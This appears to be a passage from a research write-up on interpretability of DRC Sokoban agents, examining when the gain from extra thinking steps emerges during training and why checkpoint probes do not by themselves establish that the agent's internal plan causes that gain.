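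The first version of the study suggests that training rewards the planning effect on harder levels and discourages it on easier ones. If so, the influence must be indirect, because the agent trained only on unfiltered levels. When Guez and colleagues made the collections, they found about 120 levels shared by the unfiltered and medium sets and none shared by the unfiltered and hard sets. The agent would have had to learn when to think from the unfiltered levels, some of which are difficult, and then apply that to the other sets.

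### The other configurations

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also plotted the planning effect of DRC(1,1) during training. They describe it as similar to that of DRC(3,3), but do not state when it first appears. They used the best number of thinking steps rather than always eight, which can make a weak effect seem to start earlier. We therefore cannot tell even from these two curves which agent starts to benefit first.

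DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) were each measured only once, after 100 million time steps. DRC(9,1) showed all three signs by then, but it could have acquired the behaviour before or after DRC(3,3) did.

The tiny gain of DRC(1,9) is harder to interpret because the planning effect can both rise and fall during training. A single measurement can't show whether the agent has yet to reach the stage at which thinking steps help, has passed that stage and started to take extra time by itself, or would never benefit much. It is less likely to have passed that stage, because it solves 84.9% of unfiltered levels and DRC(3,3) was a much stronger player when its planning effect began to decline.

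Comparing agents at equal skill would help explain why DRC(1,9) gains little from thinking steps. The original DRC(3,3) passed 85% on unfiltered levels somewhere between 20 and 50 million time steps, and the checkpoints of Bush and colleagues probably include one near 85%. If that checkpoint gains clearly from thinking steps, weaker play does not fully explain the small gain of DRC(1,9). If it gains little, DRC(1,9) may just need more training.

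### Why the checkpoints do not show cause

Bush and colleagues argue that the plan and the gain from thinking steps appear together because the agent uses the plan to benefit from the extra time. Their checkpoints fit this explanation, but nearly everything about an agent improves during early training, including its ability to avoid corners, find its way around boxes and estimate its return. Any of these skills would also correlate with the gain, even if it did not contribute to it.

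The 50 checkpoints do not remove this problem, because they all come from one training run and each differs only slightly from the one before. Several separate runs would be more informative. If the plan became readable earlier in some runs, the gain should also start earlier in those runs.

The probes' scores could also rise for reasons unrelated to planning. Early in training, an agent may move erratically, which makes its future behaviour hard to predict from any input. It may also push boxes less often, leaving fewer examples to train the probe on. As its play becomes more regular, a probe trained on the raw board should also improve. Training such a probe at every checkpoint would show how much of the rise comes from more predictable play. Bush and colleagues describe this comparison only for fully trained agents.

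Interventions provide better evidence of cause. In the corridor levels, adding a missing piece of the plan to the trained DRC(3,3) let it solve levels that it otherwise solved only with thinking steps. The kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues found also explain how extra ticks can lengthen a route and connect a box with a target. A better plan therefore probably causes at least some of the gain in a fully trained DRC(3,3). This evidence does not show that the same was true when the gain first appeared, or that it is true of DRC(1,1).

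Researchers could test this directly at each checkpoint by giving the agent five thinking steps, then resetting only the activations that represent the plan to the values they had after the first step. If the agent lost its gain from the extra steps, and a similar change to other activations did less harm, the improvement in the plan would be the likely cause of the gain.
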